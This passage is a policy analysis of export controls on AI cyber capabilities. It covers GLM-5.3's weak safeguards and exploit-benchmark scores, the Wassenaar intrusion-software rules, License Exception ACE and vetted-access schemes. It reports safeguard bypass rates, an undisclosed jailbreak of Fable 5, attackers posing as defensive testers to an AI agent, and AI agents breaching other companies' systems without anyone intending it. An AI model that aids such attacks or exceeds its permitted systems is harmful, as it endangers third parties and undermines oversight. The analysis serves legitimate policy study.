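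GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that simple techniques bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and their comparison doesn't cover the more determined kind of attack that the UK institute tried on Fable 5.

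Stronger safeguards would not have solved the problem. NIST (2026), the American standards institute that houses CAISI, wrote in its assessment of the earlier GLM-5.2 that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust.

#### Exploit development

The best evidence on GLM-5.3's skill comes from ExploitBench, the benchmark of 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Anthropic wrote that when it released Mythos Preview in April, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure what the model could do. ExploitBench was one of two harder benchmarks that came out soon afterwards.

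*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the news site 日本時事新聞, details the results that Japan's AI Safety Institute published on 30 October. Each task is worth up to 16 points, and a model gets all 16 if it can run code of its choice. The benchmark runs the submitted exploit and checks what it does, so a model gets no credit for merely describing a plausible attack.

| Tester | Attempts per task | GLM-5.3's average | Other models in the comparison |
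|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Not stated | about 8.7 (54.4%) | Mythos 5: 78.0%, as cited by Z.ai |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | One | 8.34 (52.1%) | Opus 4.8: 5.22 (32.6%); GLM-5.2: 3.37 (21.0%) |
| CAISI | Best of three | about 9.8 (61%) | |

Z.ai's percentages come from Baptista and Chen of Reuters. The three results for GLM-5.3 agree fairly well, given that CAISI's more generous scoring should produce a higher number.

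In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 ran code of its choice on seven of the 41 tasks, and on an eighth it could control which instruction the program executed next. Opus 4.8 reached this top level once, and GLM-5.2 never did. In July, Kimi K3 had achieved full control on none of the tasks, so within about a month the best result for an open-weight model went from no full control to a level an attacker might use.

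GLM-5.3 also seems close to Mythos Preview. It reportedly succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could be due to chance. Mythos Preview still got further through the tasks on average.

#### A misleading first result

Japan's institute almost reached the opposite conclusion because GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points in its first run, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. The testers found from the logs that the model had never called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, so any exploits it wrote there earned nothing. After they changed three settings for how the test software handled the model's earlier reasoning, GLM-5.3 called the tool 181 times instead of 19, and its score rose to 8.34. The testers could not tell which of the three changes mattered most.

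A licensing officer who relied on the first run would have declared the model harmless. The institute warned that attackers can choose their own tools and methods, so a low score under one set of conditions does not prove a model lacks the ability.

Testers can also fall behind new releases. On 2 October the same institute had reported that advanced exploit-writing ability had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It had tested GLM-5.2, but by then anyone could download GLM-5.3.

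#### What the scores leave uncertain

The Japanese testers ran the JavaScript engine by itself. A real browser has further defences, including a sandbox, so an exploit that succeeds on ExploitBench may not get an attacker into someone's computer.

According to NIST, ExploitBench measures whether a model can develop a complete exploit "given a vulnerability", so it also does not test whether the model can find a new flaw. All 41 vulnerabilities were publicly known, and GLM-5.3 may have seen analyses or even exploits of them in training. In a separate test, where models had to spot flaws planted in open-source code, the security company Irregular found signs that GLM-5.3 drew on its training data. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular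 examined. In some of those runs the memory provided an early clue, and in others it only supported something the model had already worked out.

Memorisation is a good reason to doubt that GLM-5.3 can discover new flaws as well as its scores suggest. But a model that has memorised how to exploit known flaws is still useful to attackers targeting unpatched software.

Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out whole attacks on simulated networks. The model refused none of the scenarios and completed three of the 13 at least once, Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model. In those three, it used a foothold in one application to get into internal services, worked across several machines, and repaired its scripts when they failed.

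### How far behind are open-weight models?

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed models on cyber tasks range from about four to seven months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind. CAISI reportedly estimated about four months for the same model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months for two earlier models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap seems to be shrinking.

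Comparing release dates may understate how far American developers are ahead of Chinese ones in research. The Interconnects essay *GLM-5.3* argues that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic often take months and very likely have far better models in-house.

An unreleased model doesn't help defenders, though. Their advantage depends on how long they have a model before attackers get an equally good one. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview in April, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. If the two models are roughly equal at writing exploits, the partners had a lead of four to five months.

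### What is left for a licence to protect?

Export control specialists call this problem "foreign availability", meaning that buyers can get a comparable item from another country. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, one of the laws Lutnick cited in June, states that unilateral controls are generally less effective for items that are widely available abroad.

By that standard, a new licence requirement for Fable 5 would now be hard to defend. Its safeguards usually pass risky requests to Opus 4.8, which scored considerably lower than GLM-5.3 in the Japanese test. A foreign attacker would therefore usually do better to download GLM-5.3 than to use Fable 5 as Anthropic intended. The requirement would mostly affect people who wanted Fable 5 for purposes other than attacks.

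The case for restricting Mythos 5 is stronger because it lacks most of the cyber safeguards and is well ahead of GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. An attacker with access to it would gain capabilities that no open-weight model offers yet. So would someone who found a reliable way around Fable 5's safeguards, since the two versions share their weights. The availability of comparable foreign models therefore weakens the argument for controlling a protected model only as long as its safeguards work.

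Defenders can also download GLM-5.3, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. Japan's institute proposed that security teams use results like its own to decide which flaws to fix first. If a team learns that a freely available model can exploit a flaw, the team can check whether it runs the affected software, whether outsiders can reach that software and whether the patch is installed. The institute has not yet tested whether this improves on existing ways of setting priorities.

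Only the Chinese government could have stopped Z.ai from publishing the weights, and its draft catalogue might not have prevented the release. GLM-5.3 has less than a sixth of the parameters needed to reach the draft's size threshold. Even if officials restricted the model because of its capabilities, a first open-source release would qualify for an automatic licence, which suggests that officials do not want to discourage such releases.

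### Controlling the supply of chips instead

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work at the right "chokepoints", the points in the supply chain where a few companies provide something everyone else needs. The websites that distribute models are a poor chokepoint, because anyone who already has GLM-5.3 may legally pass it on. Advanced chips for training new models are a much better one, because they are physical goods made by a few manufacturers.

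In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to control remote use of those chips. American law already required a licence to export them to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going, but such a company could rent the same chips in someone else's data centre.

Suppose a Chinese developer wants to train a model in a data centre that belongs to a Malaysian company. Under the new rule:

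1. An exporter who knows that the data centre will supply a significant amount of computing power to the Chinese developer needs a licence before shipping the chips.
2. If the data centre takes on the Chinese developer after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence.
3. If it was already serving the Chinese developer before the rule came out, it has 90 days to get a licence or face export restrictions in future.

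BIS considers these applications case by case. It also expects data centres and exporters to investigate whether a customer has hidden Chinese owners. It warns that countries that tolerate evasion may themselves face import restrictions or tighter controls.

The rule avoids the dispute over whether using a hosted model is an export, because BIS applies the licence requirement to chips, which do cross borders, and asks who will use them.

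It is also more restrained than the June letter in some respects. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, because BIS sees no comparable security threat in them. BIS is taking comments for 60 days, although the rule came into force on publication.

#### What chip controls cannot do

BIS gives "coordinated cyber-espionage and targeted cyber-disruption" as one reason for the rule, but the rule will do almost nothing to stop attackers who use GLM-5.3, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. Japan's institute estimated that all 41 ExploitBench tasks cost $679 at Z.ai's prices, or about $17 each, and took less than 75 hours in total. Nobody would notice a customer that small. Some attackers have reportedly avoided paying by running open-weight models on cloud accounts they had hijacked.

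The rule could slow the development of GLM-5.3's successors, but how much is uncertain. Z.ai more than doubled its exploit scores by continuing to train its existing base model. If such training needs much less computing power than building a new base model, a developer could make similar gains with chips it already owns. Data centres, like every other host, also have trouble finding out who is really behind a customer's account.

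#### Does denial speed up rivals?

A common objection to export controls is that they help the competitors they are supposed to hold back. Customers who cannot rely on American products buy from a rival, which uses the money and experience to improve. The June shutdown gave Z.ai such an opportunity, and Baptista and Chen report that by August the company was becoming more popular with Western developers.

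However, the shutdown cannot explain GLM-5.3's basic capabilities. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai launched the day after the letter, so the base model must already have existed. The shutdown may have brought Z.ai customers and perhaps given it more reason to hurry, but there is little sign that it improved Z.ai's technology.

A Chinese developer that loses access to American chips immediately has less computing power, but Chinese chipmakers gain a customer who may help them catch up over several years. A government that cares mainly about the next year could reasonably accept this trade-off. The case for restricting access to finished models is weaker, because when a customer is cut off, a rival developer gains the sale immediately and loses nothing it needs for training.

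### Is a delay of a few months worth having?

Advocates of restrictions can argue that a delay is useful even if open-weight models will catch up. Anthropic's partners, for example, had months to search their software with Mythos Preview before a comparable open-weight model appeared. Z.ai's two-week delay rested on similar reasoning, though maintainers took about two weeks on average to write a patch for one serious bug.

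A shrinking lead hurts the slowest defenders first. If the lead falls from seven months to four, or about 120 days, defenders who need 135 days to patch a flaw and install the fix go from 75 useful days of searching to none, while those who need only 30 days still have 90. The slowest defenders include many of the volunteers who maintain open-source software. A government would probably help them more by paying people to write and install patches than by trying to add another month to the lead.

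## What repaired the intrusion software controls, and would the same repairs work for AI?

The United States put the intrusion software controls into force in March 2022, more than eight years after the Wassenaar states agreed on them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2022) mentions twelve comments on this version, compared with almost 300 on the 2015 proposal. In the meantime, the states had narrowed the controls and exempted two kinds of defensive work, and the bureau had written a licence exception for most of what remained. The same repairs would work fairly well for AI models whose developers know who the users are, but much less well for a chat service open to anyone with an email address.

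### Why the United States went back to Wassenaar

After withdrawing its proposal in 2015, the Commerce Department first planned to write a better rule based on the same Wassenaar text. Abdollah (2016), in *US to rework arms control rule on exporting hacker tools*, reported that the White House had promised another round of public comment before Commerce issued any final rule. The article also reported that Symantec, which applied for fewer than two dozen export licences a year, had tried to count how many it would need under the proposal and stopped at 1,000.

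Jim Langevin, a Rhode Island congressman who co-chaired the Congressional Cybersecurity Caucus, thought a better American rule could not solve the problem. In a statement quoted in Alston & Bird's *Administration to Seek to Renegotiate Controversial Cybersecurity Export Control*, he said there was "simply no way to interpret the plain language" without covering important security products. Anderson and the five organisations that filed with him had argued that BIS could fix the main problems by itself. Both sides were partly right, because the Wassenaar states had to change the text to free researchers' know-how, but BIS freed most testing tools with an exception of its own.

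Langevin (2016) told the House on 29 February 2016 that the administration had decided to renegotiate the controls (*Renegotiation of Wassenaar Arrangement Intrusion Software Controls*). He thanked the National Security Council for pushing for a resolution and said 124 other House members had been involved. Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker confirmed the decision the next day in a letter to thirteen industry groups.

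According to the passage of Pritzker's letter quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2016), the United States had proposed eliminating only the control on technology for developing intrusion software, entry 4.E.1.c, and would keep discussing the other controls. Under that proposal, spyware vendors would still have needed licences for their consoles and servers. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, describes the letter more broadly, as a plan to remove the intrusion software controls.

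### Moussouris and the negotiations

The American delegation included two outside technical experts, Katie Moussouris and Iain Mulholland. Moussouris had left HackerOne and founded Luta Security. In The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*, she wrote that they attended the technical working groups from June 2016 and helped clarify the language so that it would not disrupt defensive work.

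At a security conference covered by Pindrop, a voice-security company, Moussouris said she had to explain to officials "what they were catching and what they were missing". She found them willing to listen, but the work was slow, and the delegates once spent hours arguing over a hyphen. CyberScoop's *The Wassenaar Arrangement's latest language is making security researchers very happy* reports her estimate that 90 per cent of the work was negotiating definitions. The delegates' countries disagreed on whether "technology" included source code.

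Moussouris also told CyberScoop that uncertainty about the 2013 wording had led researchers to censor themselves, even in the United States, where the controls did not yet apply. Her account is plausible and fits the case of the Northumbria student. But she overstated the problem when she said that a white paper describing an intrusion technique would have needed a licence. An unpublished paper might have needed one, but published papers were always exempt.

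The talks seemed to have failed in December 2016. Abdollah (2016), in *US fails to renegotiate arms control rule for hacking tools*, reported that the annual meeting in Vienna had not accepted the main American request. Moussouris said that some countries had become hesitant since September, and that nobody knew what the incoming Trump administration would want. The United States needed the agreement of forty other governments, so a few hesitant ones were enough to block the request.

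### What the states changed

The December 2016 meeting narrowed the entries on equipment and software. They had covered products for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software, and the new wording covers products for its "generation, command and control, or delivery". The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017), issued in February 2017, already lists amendments to both entries, and British slides from July 2017 quote the new wording, although BIS and Hinck both date the change to 2017.

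The change helped some defensive products more than others. The old wording covered malware sandboxes because they communicate with captured malware to watch it. Sandboxes do not normally command the malware, so their makers now have a good argument that they fall outside the entry. A program that automatically writes exploits still generates intrusion software, and a penetration-testing framework still delivers it. The same slides, the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017), give penetration-testing software as an example of a controlled item and list malware samples, bug bounty reports and open-source testing tools as uncontrolled.

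In December 2017 the states agreed to the larger changes. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) for that meeting lists new notes to the software and technology entries. The note on software exempts programs that only install ordinary updates, provided that the owner or administrator authorises the update and the result is not itself intrusion software or a tool for handling it. The notes on technology exempt two activities:

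- **Vulnerability disclosure** means identifying a vulnerability, reporting it to the people or organisations responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, for the purpose of resolving it.
- **Cyber incident response** means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people or organisations responsible for dealing with it.

A further note preserves each government's right to check that people who use the exemptions are complying with the controls.

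Moussouris called this an "end-use decontrol", meaning that an item is exempt from control because of what someone intends to do with it. Arms control officials dislike such exemptions because they are easy to get around. The American negotiators persuaded them with technical examples of work that no licensing office could handle. One was the response to the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack, when defenders in many countries exchanged technical information in real time.

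The states did not change the definition of intrusion software. Bill Wright of Symantec told CyberScoop that the changes dealt with "some of the most egregious impacts", but that the definition's breadth was still the basic problem. Hinck added that the new notes did not explain how the exemptions applied to specific kinds of products.

### How License Exception ACE works

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Information Security Controls*, published on 21 October 2021, adopts the revised Wassenaar entries, which on their own would require a licence for exports to every country except Canada. But it also creates License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports), which lets exporters proceed without applying for a licence. The rule drops the presumption of denial for products with zero-day or rootkit capabilities.

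BIS sorts foreign countries into groups. Group E contains embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. Group D contains countries that raise various security or weapons concerns, including China and, for some of those concerns, Israel. An exporter of a tool for handling intrusion software can work through ACE in this order:

1. If the item is going to a Group E country, or to one of its nationals, ACE does not apply.
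2. If the recipient is a government body in a Group D country, or someone acting for one, ACE does not apply. There are narrow exceptions for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan, whose national incident response teams, for example, can receive tools to deal with an attack.
3. If the recipient is a private party in a Group D country that BIS lists for national-security reasons or an arms embargo, ACE generally does not apply. It does apply if the recipient is a subsidiary of an American company, a bank or other financial firm, an insurer or a civil medical institution. It also applies to vulnerability disclosure and incident response.
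4. If the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the item on a computer system without its owner's permission, ACE does not apply, whoever the recipient is.

An exporter who gets through all four steps can send the item without filing anything with BIS. The restriction in step 3 does not apply to deemed exports, so a Chinese engineer at a private company in Boston can usually receive controlled know-how from a colleague.

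The table shows the results for a commercial penetration-testing tool, assuming that the seller has no reason to suspect misuse.

| Recipient | Does ACE apply? |
|---|---|
| Bank in London | Yes |
| Private software company in Tel Aviv | Yes |
| Israeli government ministry | No |
| Israel's national incident response team, during an attack | Yes |
| Private clinic in Shanghai | Yes |
| Private security company in Shanghai, for routine testing | No |
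| The same company, to help fix a reported flaw | Yes |
| Anyone in Iran | No |

Where ACE does not apply, the seller can ask for a licence or look for another exception. Many testing tools do not need ACE, because products with certain encryption functions fall under the separate encryption controls, which have their own exceptions. In 2015 BIS proposed removing those exceptions.

#### The Boston researchers again

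Under the revised rule, the American and German researchers who found a flaw in a Japanese router no longer need any of the licences they would have needed in 2015. The Japanese company is responsible for fixing the router, so explaining to the company how to make the exploit reliable counts as vulnerability disclosure and needs no licence. The German researcher is not responsible for fixing it, so a private conversation between the two researchers might not count as disclosure, but ACE allows it anyway. ACE also allows the transfer of a testing tool to Germany or Japan.

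The limits of the disclosure exemption matter more if the colleague is visiting from a Chinese government laboratory. ACE does not cover deemed exports to such a person, so the conversation is exempt only if it counts as disclosure. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* argues that the definition of disclosure is broad enough to include searching for flaws, collaborating on them and testing them. It also reports that BIS counts bug bounty organisers among those responsible for remediation. On that reading, a contest like Mobile Pwn2Own, from which HP withdrew in 2015, would clearly be exempt under American rules.

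### What the repairs left unsettled

The two law firms disagree about how useful ACE is. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) says the exception depends so much on the facts of each case that it helps only a narrow subset of exports. Akin Gump writes that it broadly authorises legitimate work. The rule's text supports Akin Gump, since most private customers outside Group E qualify. But DLA Piper is right that an exporter must establish many facts first, and Akin Gump itself calls the new provisions "among the most complicated" in American export rules.

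BIS expected the controls to produce 170 new licence applications a year, at a total paperwork cost of $2,520. It had no data on exports under the new entries and extrapolated from broader trade figures, so 170 is a rough guess. Even if the true number were five times as high, the whole country would need fewer licences than Symantec alone had expected to need in 2015. The cost estimate is less convincing, because BIS assigned no cost to using ACE, even though a company would still have to pay someone to work out whether it qualified.

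The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cybersecurity Items EAR FAQs* (2022) has at least 34 questions, more than the 32 that EFF cited as evidence that the 2015 proposal was unclear. In one, a penetration tester asks whether they need a licence to travel to clients with testing software on a laptop and write more of it during the job, which is ordinary work in the industry.

Bromley and Brockmann (2026) found in *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* that this kind of uncertainty has persisted. They wrote the guide at the Stockholm research institute SIPRI for supporters of a code of practice on commercial hacking tools, which 27 governments, including the United States, have endorsed. Companies told them it was unclear how the controls apply when a tester writes an exploit to check a client's defences and no vulnerability disclosure follows, for example because the tester got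 in through a known flaw that the client had forgotten to patch.

Governments also still read the entries differently. BIS does not control exploits themselves, but an official from another government told Bromley and Brockmann that the entries cover transfers of exploits unless the transfer is connected to vulnerability disclosure. A company that sells exploits to governments agreed. The only national guidance specifically about these entries is a British notice from 2015, two years before the exemptions.

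### Would an exemption for disclosure work in a chat?

The disclosure exemption depends on who receives the information. If an American researcher emails an explanation of an exploit to a router's manufacturer, investigators can later check the address and whether the company could have fixed the flaw, so anyone who abuses the exemption has to leave a false record.

If the researcher asks a hosted AI model for the same explanation, the answer goes to the researcher, who cannot fix the router. Under a strict reading, this is not disclosure, although it may be a necessary step towards it. Akin Gump's broader reading also covers testing a flaw before reporting it. But a thief could then send the same message and claim the same exemption, and the AI developer could not verify the claim by checking that the recipient was the manufacturer. The operators of the Chinese espionage campaign in September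 2025 made a similar claim when they told Anthropic's agent that their attacks were defensive tests.

The exemption suits some uses of AI better. A programmer who maintains an open-source library is responsible for fixing it and could prove this by logging in through the site that hosts the code. Anthropic is making disclosures in the ordinary sense when it searches open-source software itself and reports flaws to the maintainers. A rule on AI could exempt both uses without relying on unverified claims from users.

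A host could also give whoever asks a description of the flaw and send the working exploit only to the manufacturer's security team. That would keep the exploit from a thief, but honest researchers could not check the model's work, and some manufacturers ignore such reports.

The definition would also need rewording. Much of the help security teams want from a model is with testing their own networks, and Bromley and Brockmann's interviewees were unsure how the 2017 definitions applied to that work. An AI rule that copied those definitions would leave the same gap, which would affect more people. A separate exemption for testing with the owner's permission would close the gap, but the developer would then have to verify the permission.

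### From approved recipients to vetted access

AI developers' vetted programmes, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, already resemble an exemption by recipient, but recipients must be approved before they get the model. Under ACE, an exporter can send a tool to anyone unless a restriction applies, and decides whether one does without asking BIS. Requiring approval first is safer when a product is new and dangerous, but it favours organisations that the developer or the government has already heard of.

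The gap between the two approaches was widest in June 2026. ACE allowed an American company to send a German bank a purpose-built attack tool without a licence, provided the company had no reason to expect misuse. Lutnick's letter barred Anthropic from letting the same bank use Fable 5, even to edit a spreadsheet. Officials could reply that Fable 5 was more capable than any testing tool and that its safeguards had just failed. That might justify closer checks on the bank, but it is hard to see why BIS should disregard its established judgement about German banks.

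A vetted-access programme could borrow ACE's categories. ACE gives banks, insurers and medical institutions favourable treatment as a class, so a clinic can qualify without having a relationship with the exporter's management. An AI developer could publish a list of eligible types of organisation, such as hospitals, utilities and national incident response teams, and admit any that prove their identity. The developer would have to check more applicants, and some attackers would set up a fake clinic or buy a real one. Giving new members lower usage limits at first could reduce the damage those attackers do.

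Bromley and Brockmann describe how export licensing can also control what happens after approval, through end-user certificates in which a buyer promises not to pass an item on and accepts limits on how, where and by whom it is used. For spyware, governments may have to learn of violations from the press, their embassies or the vendor. A company hosting a model can detect violations much more easily, because it can see when an account suddenly starts working on systems that its owner never mentioned. The records that show this may also contain customers' private code and unpatched flaws, so a programme also needs strict rules on who can read them.

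Someone also has to decide disputed cases. In many countries an exporter can challenge a licence refusal in court, where the government may have to show that it followed its published criteria. When an AI company turns down a security team, the team has no licence decision to challenge. If governments come to rely on these programmes, they could reasonably ask developers to publish their criteria, give reasons for refusals and let someone outside the company hear appeals.

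#### Catching a buyer instead of a product

Governments can also restrict an unlisted item by telling the exporter that it needs a licence. Bromley and Brockmann call this a "catch-all" control, and Lutnick's letter worked in a similar way. The European Union has a catch-all control for surveillance products, but Bromley and Brockmann know of no member state that has used it. It applies only to products that were "specially designed" for covert surveillance and may be intended for repression or serious abuses. A general-purpose AI model would presumably not count as specially designed for covert surveillance.

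Britain's version depends more on the buyer. Since 2022 officials have been able to require a licence for unlisted items that may be intended for the armed forces, police or intelligence services of certain countries, including China. A British official told Bromley and Brockmann that the government had used it to stop or control exports of surveillance technology. This is a better pattern for AI, because officials do not have to decide what a model was designed for. It would have let Commerce act against a suspected Chinese intelligence customer without affecting a German bank, although it works only when somebody knows who the customer is.

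Hosted access complicates all of this. Bromley and Brockmann found that states disagree about whether using software on someone else's server, without downloading it, counts as an export and who the exporter would be. The European Union is preparing guidelines, but until governments settle the question, a vetted customer could need a licence under one country's law and not under another's, even though both adopted the same Wassenaar entries.

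### What can a developer know about its users?

ACE's condition on knowledge nearly describes the harm itself, because it covers unauthorised use but not permitted testing. A company selling a testing tool usually applies the condition once, at the time of the sale, when it knows the customer's name and has probably spoken to someone there.

The developer of a hosted model has less information at the start and more later. A new user may be only an email address, but every request reveals something about the work. Fable 5's safeguards, for example, usually flagged exploit work only after many turns. If a similar condition applied to each answer, the developer could arguably keep answering until the safeguards flagged the work, and would then have to stop or ask questions.

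However, the safeguards detect exploit work but not whether the user has permission, so a penetration tester and a criminal would both trigger them at the same turn. For attacks on live systems, a developer could ask the user to put a verification code on the target website, which is how many online services check that a customer controls a domain. Someone still trying to break in would fail this check, though an intruder who already controlled the site could pass it. The check would not help with code pasted into a chat, which could have come from anywhere.

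The phrase "reason to know" would need careful drafting for AI. A developer with complete logs arguably has reason to know about almost any misuse that a person reading them would have noticed. With hundreds of millions of users, the developer could meet that duty only with automated systems that block many innocent people. But if the rule required actual knowledge, a developer could avoid responsibility by not looking. One compromise would be to require a reasonable monitoring system and hold the developer responsible for ignoring its warnings.

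ACE dates from a time when it was reasonable to assume that a person decides whether to break into a system. Anthropic and OpenAI have since disclosed that their AI tools breached other companies' systems, although nobody wanted them to. An agent could therefore attack the wrong computer even after its developer had verified the customer's identity, purpose and permission. Preventing that requires limits on which systems the agent can reach, whatever the customer's intentions.

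None of these repairs helps much with open-weight models, because the developer does not choose the recipients and cannot see what they do.

### Public drafts and private letters

BIS made serious mistakes in its 2015 draft rule, but companies and researchers found them before the rule applied to anyone. Wiggin and Dana conclude that without the comments Commerce might have enacted a rule that harmed American industry and the government. This is probably right, although comments alone might not have been enough, because BIS had received warnings about the definition in 2014 and copied it anyway. The objectors in 2015 also had the support of large companies and more than a hundred members of Congress.

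BIS used comments again in 2021, though the law did not require it. It published the rule about 90 days before it was due to take effect and asked whether the rule would interfere with legitimate security work. After receiving the twelve comments, it postponed the start from 19 January to 7 March 2022. BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2022), published that May, revised ACE in response to the comments. According to Mondaq's *BIS Revises Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Used for Malicious Cyber Activity*, BIS clarified which partly state-owned firms count as government users and corrected a passage that had "inadvertently increased the scope of the exception". Public review can therefore expose loopholes as well as overly broad restrictions.

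Commerce's private letter to Anthropic had no public comment stage. But Commerce would not have needed 300 comments to learn that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. Officials had already been in contact with the company about the jailbreak and could have asked how it would comply.

#### The case for speed and secrecy

The process BIS used for the 2015 proposal would be too slow for some AI risks. The comment period alone lasted two months, while the entire restriction on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. The United States didn't adopt the intrusion software controls until 2022, so it went more than eight years without control list entries for spyware consoles and servers, though older encryption and wiretapping rules covered some of them. If open-weight models are only four to seven months behind, a control on an AI model that took even a year to write could come too late to matter.

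Publishing the reasons can also increase the danger. A public notice describing how the Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards would have taught everyone the method while the model was still available. Even a notice without details would have given attackers a reason to use the model as much as possible before they lost access.

These arguments support acting fast and keeping the jailbreak secret. They do not explain why Commerce also withheld its criteria for restricting a model and for lifting the restriction, which it could have published in advance without helping an attacker. A few days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that Rozenshtein quotes that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors find unacceptable risks, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Such protection would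 benefit Amodei's company, but also its competitors.

BIS can also act quickly and take comments afterwards, as it is doing with its rule on remote use of advanced chips. An emergency order on an AI model could similarly take effect at once, then expire after, say, 30 days unless officials published its legal basis, the standard they had applied and the conditions for ending it. Officials might renew weak orders by publishing a few vague paragraphs, so Congress or a court would need to be able to review renewals.

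The Wassenaar talks also suggest that a confidential process can include outside experts. The states negotiated in private, but Moussouris and Mulholland were there to explain how the wording would affect ordinary security work. Commerce could keep a small group of cleared specialists to consult within hours before sending a letter. Choosing them would be awkward, since many of the people who know these models best work for the company concerned or one of its rivals.

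Officials can also report on such orders later without revealing secrets. Britain publishes case studies of how it assessed export licences, and Switzerland publishes data on the dual-use licences it grants and refuses. Other governments are less open. The European Union began publishing more detailed figures on surveillance exports in 2025, but only 14 member states supplied data for 2022 and 2023. For AI, a short public account of each order, published once the developer had fixed the problem, would show other companies what caused the order and how to avoid one.
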